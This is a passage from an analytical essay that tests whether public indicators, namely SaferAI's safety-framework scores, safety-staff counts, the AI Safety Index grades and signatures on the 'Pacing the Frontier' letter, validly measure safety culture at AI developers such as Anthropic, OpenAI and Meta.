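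When a researcher studying AI developers finds a specific fault in the procedure, it is better to publish the result and describe the fault. Cronbach and Meehl advise running a proper study and reporting nothing in the meantime, but there are so few AI developers that each study matters, and if failures go unpublished, the published passes will look more impressive than they are. Cronbach and Meehl are right, however, that nobody should base final decisions on a test until good evidence supports it. A regulator should therefore not refuse a licence because of a low score on a questionnaire that has just failed its known-groups test.

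### Changing the groups after seeing the scores

Researchers disappointed by a result may be tempted to decide that one company was in the wrong group. In the six-company survey, moving either C or D to the other group makes the separation perfect.

This freedom raises the chance of a false success from 5% to 30%, because a researcher who may move any one company after seeing the scores can get a perfect separation in 6 of the 20 arrangements instead of one. No p-value in the published report would reflect this increase.

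Dropping awkward items or inventing a new scoring rule has the same effect. Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data for any rescored test or revised theory, because the researcher may otherwise have "gerrymandered" the theory to fit the first sample. The researcher can still describe the new grouping, as long as they call it a hypothesis and report the result under the registered labels first.

Fresh data are easiest to get for teams. A researcher with 60 teams can set 30 aside at random, use the others to improve the labels and items, and then test the final version once on the teams set aside. Six companies are too few to divide like this. Surveying the same six again a year later would not help much, because a company that scored unusually high for its group will probably do so again. Researchers have to test a new way of sorting companies on companies whose data they did not use to devise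 it.

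## What public indicators show when put to the test

Until somebody surveys staff at several AI developers, the closest substitutes are four public indicators: a score for risk culture in published safety policies, a count of safety staff, a set of report-card grades and a letter that employees signed. A researcher can treat each as a culture measure and test whether it separates the developers as theory predicts.

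Of the six developers sorted earlier by founding purpose, only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence gave safety as their main purpose, and Safe Superintelligence is missing from the policy scores, the staff count and the grades. The prediction is therefore only that Anthropic will score above OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic would come top on any one indicator by chance one time in five. Coming top on all four wouldn't add much evidence, because anything else unusual about Anthropic, such as how much it publishes, could put it first each time.

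### Credit for what a policy mentions

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks (their published policies on catastrophic risk) on 65 criteria. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and 75%, 90% or 100% for fuller treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may"). One researcher scored the governance criteria, which include risk culture, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Because the reviewers started from a colleague's scores, their agreement doesn't show that independent coders would have given the same ones.

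NVIDIA scored highest on the risk-culture item, with 75%. Anthropic and xAI scored 50% each, and Google DeepMind scored 25%. The other eight scored 10% or less, including OpenAI with 10% and Meta with 0%.

Anthropic therefore tied with xAI. An exact test on the five labelled developers gives a probability of two in five, because labelling xAI the "safety" company would produce the same gap. The tie depends on how generously the scorers read one sentence about xAI's optional staff survey on AI progress. If they had given xAI 25% for the survey, Anthropic would have led the five alone.

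NVIDIA's first place is stranger, because the company mainly sells chips. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the framework that earned the 75%, states that NVIDIA is not currently developing frontier models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA's framework emphasises risks in particular domains and doesn't focus solely on catastrophic ones. SaferAI's researchers suggest that companies outside the frontier may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them.

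This order could mean either that the item measures documents rather than culture, or that the founding label is wrong about which companies have strong cultures.

The passages that earned the credit support the first reading. In its framework, NVIDIA promises regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, and risk-aware practices in daily work. These would be good for safety if they happened, but the scorers could not check whether they did. Anthropic earned its 50% for compulsory information security training. As long as that training stayed in the policy, a scorer applying this item would have had no reason to change the score when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

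The scores also don't agree with each other as measures of one culture should. A neighbouring item covers support for speaking up, such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI helped to write, got 0% for risk culture and 90% for speaking up. NVIDIA got 75% and 10%. Across all 12 companies, the two items correlate at only about 0.25, although with so few companies the true figure could plausibly be between −0.4 and 0.7.

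The label may also be wrong, but anyone who argues that from these scores must also accept that NVIDIA has the strongest risk culture of the 12 companies, based on a policy for models it wasn't building. SaferAI's researchers don't claim that it does. They say they assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it, and point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation its framework had promised.

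Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 framework, which it replaced in February 2026. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and their scores reflect those revisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approach, and SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026.

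### Safety staff as a share of the workforce

Counting safety staff avoids relying on companies' written promises. In March 2026, Glass.ai estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. The firm made the estimate for the column in Mint after the companies declined to give the columnist their own figures. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work.

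The founding label predicts that Anthropic has the largest share of employees working on safety, but the column doesn't give each company's safety staff and headcount, so readers can't rank the four from it. How Anthropic compares with the other three combined depends on its headcount. Anthropic had 119 of the 373 safety staff, or 32%. If it also had 32% of the 11,000 employees, about 3,500 people, its share of employees working on safety would equal that of the other three combined. With 2,000 employees, its share would be 6.0% and theirs 2.8%. With 4,000, its share would be 3.0% and theirs 3.6%, and the prediction would fail.

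Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It included people who work on alignment, keep models secure, or try to stop models from harming users' mental health. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who are typically outsiders paid to find faults. Including outsiders inflates the safety count if the 11,000 covers only employees.

In response to the estimate, OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic objected that all its key teams work on safety. This is the most serious objection for a culture measure, because it challenges the idea that safety work belongs to identifiable people.

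Job titles give this objection some support. Many of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed the letter discussed below give only the title "Member of Technical Staff", while signatories at Google and Meta more often give titles such as "Research Engineer, AI Safety". Glass.ai looked for safety workers with generic titles, but it probably missed more of them at companies where such titles are common.

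Anthropic gave no number to support its claim of "embedded across all its key teams." The claim could be tested with project records. If it is true, engineers outside Anthropic's safety teams should spend more of their time on safety work than engineers in similar jobs elsewhere. Until a company releases such records, the count is not evidence for or against the founding label.

Even accurate figures for the share of staff working on safety would be hard to interpret as a measure of culture. A company might hire safety staff in response to a string of incidents. A reorganisation can also change the count without changing the work. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, for example, a count by team name would have fallen even if every member had continued the same research elsewhere in the company.

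### Reviewers who know the companies

The AI Safety Index is the most ambitious of the four indicators. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, received evidence sheets on each company and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

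Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI (C, 2.28), Google DeepMind (C, 2.01) and Meta (D+, 1.32). The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The founding label passes the known-groups test here, to the extent that a single company can show this. The governance domain is the closest to safety culture. One of its four indicators covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns, based on leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents. The table compares the governance and overall grades with two of SaferAI's scores.

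| Developer | Risk culture in framework | Speaking up in framework | Index: governance | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | C− | C |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 50% | 75% | F | F |

xAI is the sharpest disagreement. SaferAI's researchers credited the whistleblower protections that its framework promises, while the Index reviewers also had evidence about the company's structure and conduct. Meta shows how misleading even a good policy can be. The institute calls the quality of its whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

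The reviewers almost certainly knew the companies' reputations, because they work in the field, the sheets are specific to each company, and part of the evidence is investigative journalism. Reputation is especially likely to affect grades on the reporting indicator, which covers leaders' public behaviour and past scandals, because these also shape reputations. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, so a general impression of a company could influence the weights as well as the grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far the reviewers agreed.

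Some features of the grades suggest that they don't reflect only reputation. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work and gave it only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Since the previous edition, Meta has also climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh, with a largely unchanged panel, although their reputations could also have changed in those six months.

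A second panel could grade routine facts, such as whether a policy lists a reporting channel outside the company, from sheets with company names removed. Reviewers would still recognise some companies, but if grades from the named and unnamed sheets differed greatly anyway, that would be strong evidence of contamination.

Openness is another rival explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai were the only companies to return the institute's own survey, and they are also the top five in the Index. If answering were unrelated to the grades, the chance of this match would be 1 in 126. Nobody predicted the pattern in advance, and Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, so a link between answering and grades is only a hypothesis. It is plausible because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators and gives the reviewers more evidence to credit. Careful companies may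 also be more willing to answer. The institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

### Who signed, and how safe it was to sign

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement of 28 July 2026, is the only one of the four indicators that comes from employees themselves. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A GitHub user, akrolsmir, copied the list of signatories that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 names: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other employers. At least ten of those 18 worked at Thinking Machines, Inherent,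 Microsoft or Amazon, so at most eight worked at xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day.

The raw counts of signers fit the founding label, but a fair comparison has to account for headcount. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees at the time, about 11% of them signed. OpenAI would match that share if it had about 3,100 employees, but it had over 3,000 a year earlier and has probably grown since, so its share was probably lower.

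Google and Meta are harder to compare because they do much more than build AI models. If all 191 Google signatories worked at Google DeepMind, which has about 4,000 people, they would make up just under 5% of its staff. But one of them works at Google Cloud, and many others give no division. Meta's 62 signatories include a content producer and an engineer at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. A fair comparison would need counts of signatories and employees in the same kinds of job at each company.

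Even correct shares would partly measure how safe employees felt signing. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, so their employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Google's head of AI safety and Meta's chief scientist also signed, which may have reassured their colleagues, but that offers less protection than a company's endorsement. Anthropic's signatories include a recruiter and sales staff, which could mean that concern about AI reaches well beyond its research teams, or that employees were following the company's position.

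Anonymous signatures could help distinguish fear of signing from lack of interest. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names, but the list still shows their employers. If a much larger share of Meta's signatories than of Anthropic's were anonymous, signing probably felt riskier at Meta, and its low count would be weaker evidence of what staff believe. The comparison would miss people too frightened to sign even anonymously. Dates would also help, because a signature from before the official endorsements is better evidence of an employee's own view.

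Signatures are also ambiguous evidence about the employer. Staff may sign because their company takes the danger seriously or because they think it doesn't. Anthropic's 533 signatories include Jacob Coxon, who resigned in protest less than two months later. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to delaying their own project, because signatories accept, as Axios notes, that no lab is in a position to slow down alone. At best, the count measures own commitment, the first of the four kinds of survey item, and provides almost no evidence about management's priorities.

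### Predicted and observed orders

The table compares each result with the founding prediction. The labels come only from founding documents, so none of the four indicators serves as both label and score. Grouping companies by their Index grades and then testing the groups with SaferAI's scores would not keep label and score independent, because the Index's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence.

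| Indicator | Predicted order | Observed order | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-culture item in safety frameworks | Anthropic above OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | NVIDIA 75%; Anthropic and xAI 50%; Google DeepMind 25%; OpenAI, Microsoft, Magic and Cohere 10%; Meta, Amazon, G42 and Naver 0% | Scorers credit what a document mentions, whether or not the company does it |
| Safety staff as a share of employees | Anthropic above OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | Unknown; 119 safety staff at Anthropic and 254 at the other three combined | Job titles reveal safety work better at some companies than at others |
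| AI Safety Index, overall grade | Anthropic above OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Reviewers know the companies' reputations and have more evidence on open companies |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Anthropic's share of employees above those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI | By count only: Anthropic 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, xAI 8 at most | Signing felt safer where the employer had endorsed the letter |
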